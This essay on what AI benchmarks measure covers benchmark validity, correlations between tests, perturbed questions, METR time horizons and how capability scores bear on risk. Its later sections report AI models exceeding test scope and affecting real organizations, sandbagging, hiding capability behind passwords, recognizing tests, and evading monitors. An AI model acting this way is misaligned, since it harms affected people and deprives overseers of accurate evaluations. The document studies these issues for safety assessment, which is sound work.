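The most thorough evidence on content comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept.

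Coverage also depends on how a benchmark's makers choose items. About 17% of the benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their items, while at least 27% relied partly on readily available data. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

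A test can also measure something its makers did not intend. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a special format, such as the structured text that programs exchange. A model that reasons correctly but misplaces a bracket loses marks for reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately and letting the model retry, so that testers can tell formatting errors from reasoning errors.

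Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Branford and Kraft conclude from findings like these that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. That goes too far, because a test may be valid even if its paper offers no evidence that it is. The percentages are also approximate, because agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review ends in 2024, so it does not cover the benchmarks that companies now cite most.

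### Do differently named tests give different results?

Suppose a company reports one score for "reasoning" and another for "knowledge". If these are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models in much the same order, while a reasoning test and a knowledge test should rank them less similarly. The table shows how five imaginary models rank on two reasoning tests, and two possible sets of results for a pair of knowledge tests.

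| Model | Reasoning 1 | Reasoning 2 | Knowledge 1, case A | Knowledge 2, case A | Knowledge 1, case B | Knowledge 2, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| W | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

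where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The reasoning tests disagree only about V and W, by one place each, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

In case A the knowledge tests also correlate with each other at 0.9, but their correlations with the reasoning tests average only 0.1, which supports separate scores. In case B the average correlation is 0.85 between tests with the same label and about 0.83 between tests with different labels. A buyer who knew only a model's reasoning rank could guess its knowledge rank almost as well as its rank on another reasoning test, so the two labels would add very little. Five models are far too few for a real study, which should use dozens.

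Real benchmarks look like case B. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026) examined 56 benchmarks, removed the saturated or unreliable ones, and compared the rankings of 53 models on the remaining 48. Except for summarization, rankings agreed about as well between tests of differently named capabilities as between tests of the same one.

The researchers also estimated each model's ability from part of the data and used it to predict which individual questions in the rest the model would get right. They measured accuracy as the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted success than one it got wrong. Estimating separate abilities for a reasoning test and a knowledge test, instead of one shared ability, improved accuracy by only 0.011. For two reasoning tests the improvement was 0.016, so reasoning tests differed from one another at least as much as they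 differed from knowledge tests.

The method can detect a difference when one exists. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. For pairs with one benchmark of each type, separate estimates improved the prediction by 0.062, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

BBQ, a well-known benchmark of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model that answers "John" may hold a stereotype or may reason badly, and the accuracy score can't distinguish the two. The way testers mark answers can also matter more than the subject. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal,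 a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared name did.

None of this proves that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so their scores on any two tests will rise together even if the abilities are separate. A partial correlation removes such a shared trend:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

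Suppose two reasoning tests correlate at 0.9, a reasoning test and a knowledge test correlate at 0.8, and every test correlates at 0.85 with the models' release date. The first two correlations look similar, but removing the effect of date reduces them to 0.64 and 0.28. The 56-benchmark study did not remove the effect of general ability in this way, as its researchers acknowledge. It shows that current benchmarks fail to separate the abilities they name, but not whether better benchmarks could.

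### Do the scores predict anything else?

Some recent benchmarks, which researchers call economic, imitate paid work. GDPval tests professional tasks, and others involve using a computer's command line or handling a customer's banking request. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether such benchmarks measure anything that academic ones do not. Zhu used the scores of 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, on twelve benchmarks, four of them economic.

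Zhu's structural test used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores rise and fall together. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. To decide how many factors were real, Zhu compared the strength of each with what random numbers would produce. The second factor's strength was 0.91, below the random threshold of 1.57. By the rule Zhu had set in advance, there was only one factor, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate group.

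The predictive test, however, showed that the benchmarks contain some information that a single average loses. Zhu set aside one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A single average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the missing scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, a modest but statistically significant gain.

The tests give different results partly because their standards differ. A factor has to explain a lot of shared variation to be distinguishable from noise in 96 configurations, while even a small improvement in prediction can be statistically reliable. But the three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks by a similar amount, so the gain is not evidence of a special economic ability. They also helped only when Zhu used linear prediction methods, which fitted best, and the advantage reversed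 with decision-tree methods.

Zhu's predictions also stay within one leaderboard. An average that predicts GDPval scores predicts results on a test made of work tasks and marked by that test's rules. An employer wants to know whether the average also predicts useful work in a particular office, and finding out requires measuring that work, as Zhu also notes.

### Is there a general ability behind the scores?

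In 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can measure general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He walks through arbitrary collections, such as the Carrot Room, until a door marked "Everything Else" leads him outside. In their view, benchmarks of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" are also finite collections, which particular people assembled from what was available without a theory of the ability to determine what to include. They accept that benchmarks are useful for specific practical tasks, such as transcribing speech.

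Researchers who find a general factor reply that a finite test can be informative about things outside it if performance on many tasks rises and falls together, just as a doctor can learn about a patient's whole body from a blood sample. Zhu cites a study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac in which 591 models took twelve tests and the average correlation between tests was 0.73. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests are also positively correlated, and many interpret this as evidence of general intelligence.

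Researchers dispute what the factor represents. Kearns argues that in language models it is largely a stand-in for size. On one public leaderboard, a single factor explained 72% of the shared variation and followed the number of parameters. In Zhu's newer data, which covers models whose parameter counts are mostly unpublished, the factor followed release date instead, which accounted for about half of its variation. Larger and newer models may really be more capable in general, so these findings don't make the factor an illusion. But anyone who calls it "intelligence" is making the mistake that McDermott described, unless they can show that it measures more than how much computing and research went into each model. The number of factors also depends on the method. Other studies that Zhu cites found three and eight.

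The computer scientist Moritz Hardt takes a third position. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be repaired. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt argues that rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not. His best evidence is ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that researchers made the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could. When they trained the major ImageNet programs on it from scratch, the programs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

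Rankings are less stable when a new test removes a shortcut. Across the sixteen programs that Jia and Liang tested, the rank correlation between F1 on the original paragraphs and F1 after the most damaging sentences were added is only about 0.45. One program, BiDAF, fell from third place to twelfth, and another rose from seventh to first. Some reshuffling was likely because many of the original scores were close, but a buyer who expected misleading text would have chosen the wrong program from the original ranking.

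Hardt himself thinks that language models have weakened the case for rankings. One reason is that models differ in how much test-like material was in their training data. He suggests training every model on the same practice material before testing it, so that none ranks higher just because it had more practice. Another reason is that leaderboards now combine many tests, which can make the order of two models depend on which others are included. Suppose model P beats model Q on two tests and loses on a third. P's average rank is 1.33 and Q's is 1.67, so P leads. Now add two weaker models that come last on the first two tests but fall between Q and P on the third. P drops to fourth on the third test, its average rank becomes 2, and Q takes the lead although neither model has changed.

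The three positions explain different facts. Raji and colleagues explain why a program could match people on SQuAD yet fail when a sentence was added. The general factor explains why an average of eleven benchmarks predicts a twelfth so well. Hardt's view explains how ImageNet could guide a decade of research although its accuracy figures did not transfer. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo suggests that part of the disagreement arises because people use the same score both to guide progress and to certify that a system is ready for use, and a benchmark can do the first without doing the second.

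The correlations between test scores are strong evidence that a model's score on one test predicts its scores on similar tests, but weak evidence about anything else, including general ability. Factor analysis can only use differences between models, so if every model completely lacked some ability, such as learning a job over several months, the factor would not reflect it. The correlations could also weaken as soon as developers train for one particular test. Chess training, for example, raised the model QUEEN's rating by more than 900 points.

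Some experiments could separate the views. Researchers could use today's scores to predict how models will do on work unlike any existing benchmark, publish the predictions, and then test them. Accurate predictions would support a general factor, but if they succeeded only on exam-like tasks, that would favour Raji and colleagues. Comparing models of the same size and date would show how much of the factor remains without the general trend. If rankings changed after every model was given the same practice material, the original order must have depended partly on preparation.

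### Altering the question but not its logic

To check for shortcuts without settling that dispute, a tester can change a question in ways that should not matter to someone who has the ability, and see whether the score falls. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems altered models' scores considerably.

The best-known check of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 conference paper by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The strongest models' scores fell only slightly. In another version, the researchers added an irrelevant remark to the problems, and scores fell further. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller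 than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. The score of o1-preview, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, fell from about 95% to 77%. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had the largest drop, about 65 points.

The extra remark plays the same role in an arithmetic problem as Jia and Liang's distracting sentence, but the study didn't compare the models with people. Some people would also subtract the small kiwis, because they would assume that a teacher had a reason to mention them. Without knowing how many people would do this, a reader can't tell how much of the fall in scores is specific to the models.

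In August 2025 Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford took 68 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that knows why the other options are wrong should still succeed. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for o3-mini, which both reason at length before answering, and by 38 for Llama 3.3, which does not. The altered questions may be harder for doctors too, and with only 68 of them the margins of error are wide. Still, the large difference between models suggests that those whose accuracy fell most had relied more on recognizing a familiar answer.

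The opposite test keeps the wording nearly the same and changes the logic. For MATH-Perturb, also from 2025, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues made small edits to hard competition problems so that the usual method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the edited problems. These may simply be harder, but the researchers also found models applying the old method where it did not fit. Jia and Liang had found the same weakness in 2017, when programs did not notice that a small change of wording had changed the meaning.

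All these results describe models that companies have since replaced, so they are not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would subtract the small kiwis. In the more recent chess study by Pleiss and colleagues, GPT-5 had less trouble with strange positions when it reasoned for longer. This result and the leading models' success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the weakness has become smaller and depends on how much a model reasons, but they do not show that it has gone. Anyone who claims today that models still fail, or no longer fail, when the wording changes should rerun the altered questions on current models.

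On a behavioural account of understanding, altered questions are better evidence than the original benchmark, because they are new cases that a shortcut is less likely to get right. If a model handled many kinds of alteration as reliably as a competent person does, it would understand the subject in that sense. On a mechanistic account, a failure is more informative than a success. The answer "Jeff Dean" gives evidence of how the program reaches its answers, but a program that answers "Elway" may be following the meaning of the paragraph or using a shortcut that the added sentence did not disturb. Researchers would have to examine the program's internal workings to tell which. On Searle's account, neither answer is relevant, since a program could pass every such test without consciously grasping what a quarterback is.

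## Checking whether a capability result bears on risk

Even a sound test of a dangerous ability leaves much of the question about danger open. A locksmith can open most front doors, for example, but few people worry about locksmiths.

### Four things that harm depends on

The harm an AI system causes depends on what it can do, what it tends to do, who can use it and what safeguards are in place. Similarly, the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act separates a model's capabilities from its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what the setting in which people use it makes possible) (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025, *Bench-2-CoP*). That setting includes access and safeguards.

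For a system that can hack, the four questions and the evidence they need are:

| Factor | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can it break into a computer when someone asks and nothing stops it? | hacking tests without safeguards |
| Tendency | Does it attack computers that nobody asked it to attack? | records of its behaviour in many settings |
| Access | Who can run it, and at what price? | release terms, prices, security against theft |
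| Safeguards | How often do refusals, monitoring and bans stop an attacker? | attempts by skilled testers to get past them |

Testers can answer only the first question from a capability score, but they sometimes learn about the second by reading what the model did in the same runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organizations.

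The number of flags Mythos 5 captured would measure its ability. The nine runs are evidence of a tendency to stray, at a rate of 21% in this setting (95% interval about 11% to 35%). A model less skilled at hacking might have strayed just as often but done less damage.

Evidence about tendencies is hard to interpret, because the same act can have different causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a statement it later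 walked back. That explanation would not apply to the AISI test, where the internet connection was intentional, although Mythos 5 may still have misjudged which systems were part of the exercise.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. Many of the transcripts came from runs in which the model had no internet connection and therefore no opportunity to attack anyone, so four in 481 million is not a useful rate.

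### From a hacking score to a statement about risk

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra turned 39.0% of a set of recent software flaws into working attacks. A headline writer might conclude that AI can now break into four computer systems in ten. Getting from the score to any claim about break-ins takes at least five more steps:

1. **Finding a target.** The test gives the model a flaw. A criminal also needs an organization that runs the flawed software and has not installed the fix.
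2. **Doing damage.** A working attack gets an outsider in. A thief must then find something valuable and take it before the defenders notice.
3. **Getting the model to help.** Anthropic describes running hacking tests without safeguards as standard practice, whereas a criminal has to get past the refusals built into released models such as Astra.
4. **Trying again.** A criminal whose request is refused can reword it or open another account.
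5. **Comparing with what would have happened anyway.** Some attackers would have succeeded with older tools, and defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws first.

Some invented figures show how much these steps matter. Suppose criminals choose 1,000 organizations that run flawed software and ask the model for an attack on each. Safeguards block 95% of the requests, which leaves 50. The model produces a working attack for 39% of those, or about 20. Half of those targets have already installed the fix, and defenders stop 60% of the remaining attacks, so about four succeed.

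With a perfect test score, about ten attacks would succeed. With the original score and safeguards that blocked only half of the requests, 39 would succeed. In this example, the quality of the safeguards matters more than the difference between a score of 39% and one of 100%. A 95% refusal rate also offers less protection if criminals can retry. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries twenty times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

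A defensible statement about risk would be: "Someone who could use Astra without its safeguards could turn about two in five recent flaws of the kind tested into working attacks, far more than with the previous model. The test did not measure how well the safeguards hold or how fast organizations install fixes, and the effect on crime depends heavily on both."

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. No capability test could have revealed the gap, but according to the commentary, it worsened Anthropic's assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

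Even the capability part of such a statement is becoming harder to support. Astra's 100% on the older flaws in the same benchmark suggests that the tests are saturating. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, who said that its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered those tests "useless". Slater sells AI-driven attack testing, so he benefits from describing AI attackers as formidable, but Astra's score is consistent with his account.

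A saturated hacking test shows a risk assessor that the model can do what the test requires, but it gives no upper limit on what else the model can do. US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing leading models. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of training data and out of criminals' hands, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tasks are any good.

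### Do benchmarks cover the most dangerous abilities?

Many tests measure hacking ability, but the EU's code also lists abilities that could let an AI system escape human control, including evading oversight, copying itself and doing AI research on its own. Prandi and colleagues examined how much common benchmarks test these abilities.

The researchers identified the benchmarks used in five leading AI companies' documents and selected five of them, plus a newer one. A language model then classified all 194,955 questions by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the code, and the researchers checked its classifications against those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to "hallucinate", or present false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading oversight,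 self-replication or autonomous AI development.

The choice of benchmarks partly explains the zero. All six ask questions with short answers, and a multiple-choice question can't test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The researchers left out programming tests, which are closer to AI research. Their own survey lists a biological-risk test from SecureBio that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but it is not among the six.

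The total is also a poor guide to the study's breadth, because two benchmarks, MMLU and BBQ, supply 89% of the questions. MMLU, a test of academic subjects, is listed as supplying 115,700. That matches the size of its complete download, which includes about 99,800 practice questions for training models and about 14,000 questions from the test itself.

Later writers have overstated the finding. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites it as zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus". Prandi and colleagues wrote "the entire benchmark corpus", meaning the six benchmarks they studied. The broader claim was already false when their paper appeared in August 2025. METR published RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that human experts also attempted, in November 2024. AISI released RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running,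 in April 2025. SHADE-Arena, published in June 2025, tests whether an agent can carry out a secret harmful task while another model monitors it.

The original finding still matters to anyone who reads company announcements. The general-knowledge and reasoning scores that companies advertised in 2025, however high, provided no direct evidence about these three abilities.

Newer work has partly filled the gap. In January 2026, METR described a prototype test of whether monitors can catch agents doing side tasks and whether agents can evade them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) goes beyond benchmarks and describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

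But tests of agents have their own faults. Caban cites a review of ten popular ones that found badly designed tasks in seven and unsound scoring in seven. In one test of airline booking, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, presumably because the right outcome was often to leave a booking alone. The better tests of dangerous abilities are also becoming too easy to measure further progress. According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated. The main shortage in late 2026 is therefore of tests that are both sound and hard enough.

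### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has no fixed maximum score. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would take. It matters for risk because a serious cyberattack or a research project requires many steps in a row, and a model that loses track of what it is doing after an hour can't finish one by itself.

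METR estimates a horizon in three stages. It first pays people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, or makes an estimate if nobody has. It then has the model attempt the same tasks. Finally it fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the chance is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and β is 0.7. A 3-hour task is two halvings shorter, so the model's chance is 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80%. On a 48-hour task it is about 20%.

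A 12-hour time horizon, which people often misread, refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours. A model with that horizon may finish such tasks in minutes, but it fails half of them, so it cannot replace an employee for a day and a half.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of METR's tasks were long enough for the model to fail. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at year's end would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40.

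METR added longer tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the horizon had reached about a work week for recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, and was doubling every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was a doubling every seven months. If a work week is 40 hours, the November result was already at the upper end of Cotra's range.

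#### How firm are the numbers?

Two reanalyses in late 2026 tested different parts of METR's method. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian questioned the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range the relationship was close to METR's straight line. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

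The other reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined the human times. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that the horizons were less certain. METR's averages leave out people who gave up, who would probably have needed longer than those who finished. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours.

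The trend could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. Newer models would get too little credit, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Neither reanalysis addresses what kind of work the tasks represent. Most of the tasks have an answer that software can check, and developers can train models on such work by rewarding correct answers. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of them useful. A horizon of a work week on programming tasks is therefore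 weak evidence that a model could choose a research direction and pursue it for a week.

### Comparing scores with results at work

Field studies measure what happens when people use AI in their own jobs. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39%. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time reviewing and correcting them. After the trial they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

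The benchmark scores of the day were correct, but they came from automatic tests of whether code ran, whereas these developers also had to meet their projects' standards for style, documentation and fit with the rest of the code. Anyone relying on the scores would have overestimated how useful the tools were to experts on familiar projects. Applying the 19% figure to AI programming in general would also have been a mistake, because newer models could do more a few months later than it suggested.

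In METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025, developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. But 30% to 50% of the developers told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so METR thought the true benefit was likely to be larger than its estimates.

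Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's impressions. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts the size of that figure, with good reason, because the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI saved them time.

#### OpenAI's record of its own agents

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published internal figures in *Research acceleration*. It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model.

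The 46% looks low compared with METR's results. By the formula above, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete more than half of 3-hour tasks, and with a β of 0.7 it should complete 93%. OpenAI's researchers had access to models at least as good as Astra, so the difference needs an explanation.

Part of the discrepancy may arise because OpenAI's tasks were less clearly specified than METR's, and part may come from how METR measures human time. The people who attempt METR's tasks are usually new to the code, and in 2025 METR found that such outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's two to four hours refer to its own staff, a 3-hour task there might be a 15- to 54-hour task on METR's scale. The formula then gives success rates between about 43% and 73%, a range that includes OpenAI's 46%. This calculation is rough, but it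 shows how a horizon of a work week and a failure rate above half on 3-hour tasks can both be accurate.

The uneven results bear on the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that people can no longer oversee it. The overall gain depends on the parts of the work that AI does not speed up. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times as fast. Making half of the work ten times as fast therefore makes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast. Someone assessing this risk should look first at tasks with low success rates, such as 25%, because progress on those would most increase how much research can proceed without people.

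The most direct evidence about that speed is hard to check from outside. METR studied Anthropic's research with extensive access to private data, and Newsroom America summarizes its conclusion as a possible doubling of the speed of AI progress there. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help competitors. Readers therefore can't weigh most of it themselves.

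### When a model can do more than its score suggests

Underestimating a model matters most in a risk assessment. The most common cause is weak elicitation, when testers put too little effort into getting the model's best performance. OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings. A criminal group or a hostile state could spend months on improvements that a tester had no time to try.

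A model can also perform below its ability even when the test setup is sound. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that, in some settings, a model may do worse work than it is capable of without disclosing that it is doing so. Longer time limits and better tools do not solve this, because the model is not using the ability it has.

Additional training sometimes reveals an ability that a test missed. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. A tester without the password would have concluded that the models were weak. The researchers found that further training on a few good examples of the task often restored the hidden ability. A model that hides its ability on purpose, without having been trained to, might be harder to correct, especially if the testers have no good examples to train it on.

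Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July 2026, lists among its limitations that the models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, and might recognize tests more often than it believes. A model that recognizes a test can behave well or perform poorly in it and act differently elsewhere.

### When the case for safety rests on inability

A test's potential to miss an ability matters most when a company argues that its model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first main claim in Anthropic's case on this risk is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its report rated the risk as low, up from very low in the previous edition.

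In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that case. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training in good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

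Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Their agreement that risk was low is therefore a judgement about Anthropic's evidence, not an independent measurement.

A model that can't plan and carry out a long covert operation won't succeed at one, whatever its aims, so inability is in principle a reasonable argument for safety. But failing a test is strong evidence of inability only if a capable model would probably have passed. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model without it always fails the test. If a model with the ability would pass 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 4% (0.03/0.73). If it would pass only half the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 18% (0.15/0.85), which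 may be far too high when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

Saturation creates a different difficulty, because a test that a model passes can't set an upper limit on its abilities. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and because the results, together with a little extra information from Anthropic, fitted the existing trend. These grounds are sensible, but a model could depart from the trend in ways that the tasks are too easy to show.

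By November METR was less sure whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The argument that a company's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe also goes out of date quickly. The October review appeared about three months after the July date it assessed, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the longest horizon would have grown by about 80% in between. A company that makes this argument has to repeat its tests with harder tasks whenever it has a substantially better model. Once it can no longer show this, its case will depend on safeguards and on the models' tendencies, where METR found Anthropic's evidence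 least convincing.

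## Writing a calibrated statement of capability

Anyone who reports a test result has to summarize what a system did in a few sentences that other people will act on. A good statement has eight parts. This table shows them for an invented AI system that drafts the letters patients take home from hospital.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | The system drafted letters summarizing a hospital stay from the patient's notes. |
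| Conditions and help | It worked on one heart ward, and a nurse first filled in any missing test results. |
| Successes out of attempts | Doctors judged 174 of 200 letters (87%) fit to send unchanged. |
| Uncertainty | For similar patients on that ward, the true rate is probably between 82% and 91%. |
| Fair comparison | Junior doctors with the same completed notes wrote 184 fit letters out of 200. |
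| Known failures | Eleven of the 26 faulty letters gave the wrong dose of a medicine that had changed during the stay. |
| Generalization and confidence | There is an 80% chance that at least 80% of letters would pass on the hospital's other adult wards. Nobody has tried the system with children. |
| What would change the claim | The hospital will withdraw the claim if fewer than 80 of the next 100 letters pass on another ward. |

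The range of 82% to 91% allows only for chance in which 200 patients were on the ward. The 80% chance also allows for differences between wards, which nobody can calculate from one ward's letters, so someone has to estimate their effect by judgement. If a company publishes only the range, readers may think it covers differences between wards too.

Even the 87% depends on a judgement about what counts as success. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is always an inference from a theory of what it means to be capable, and propose an "Evaluation Card" on which testers write down their assumptions. Here, the doctors assumed that a letter with a clumsy sentence was fit to send but one with a wrong dose was not. Listing the known failures matters for the same reason, because a system with more errors but no wrong doses might be safer.

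### Three headlines rewritten

The probabilities in these rewritten statements are judgements, and another careful writer might choose different ones.

*Before:* "Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator" (Plumb's headline in 1954).

*After:* "Computer translates sixty prepared Russian sentences"

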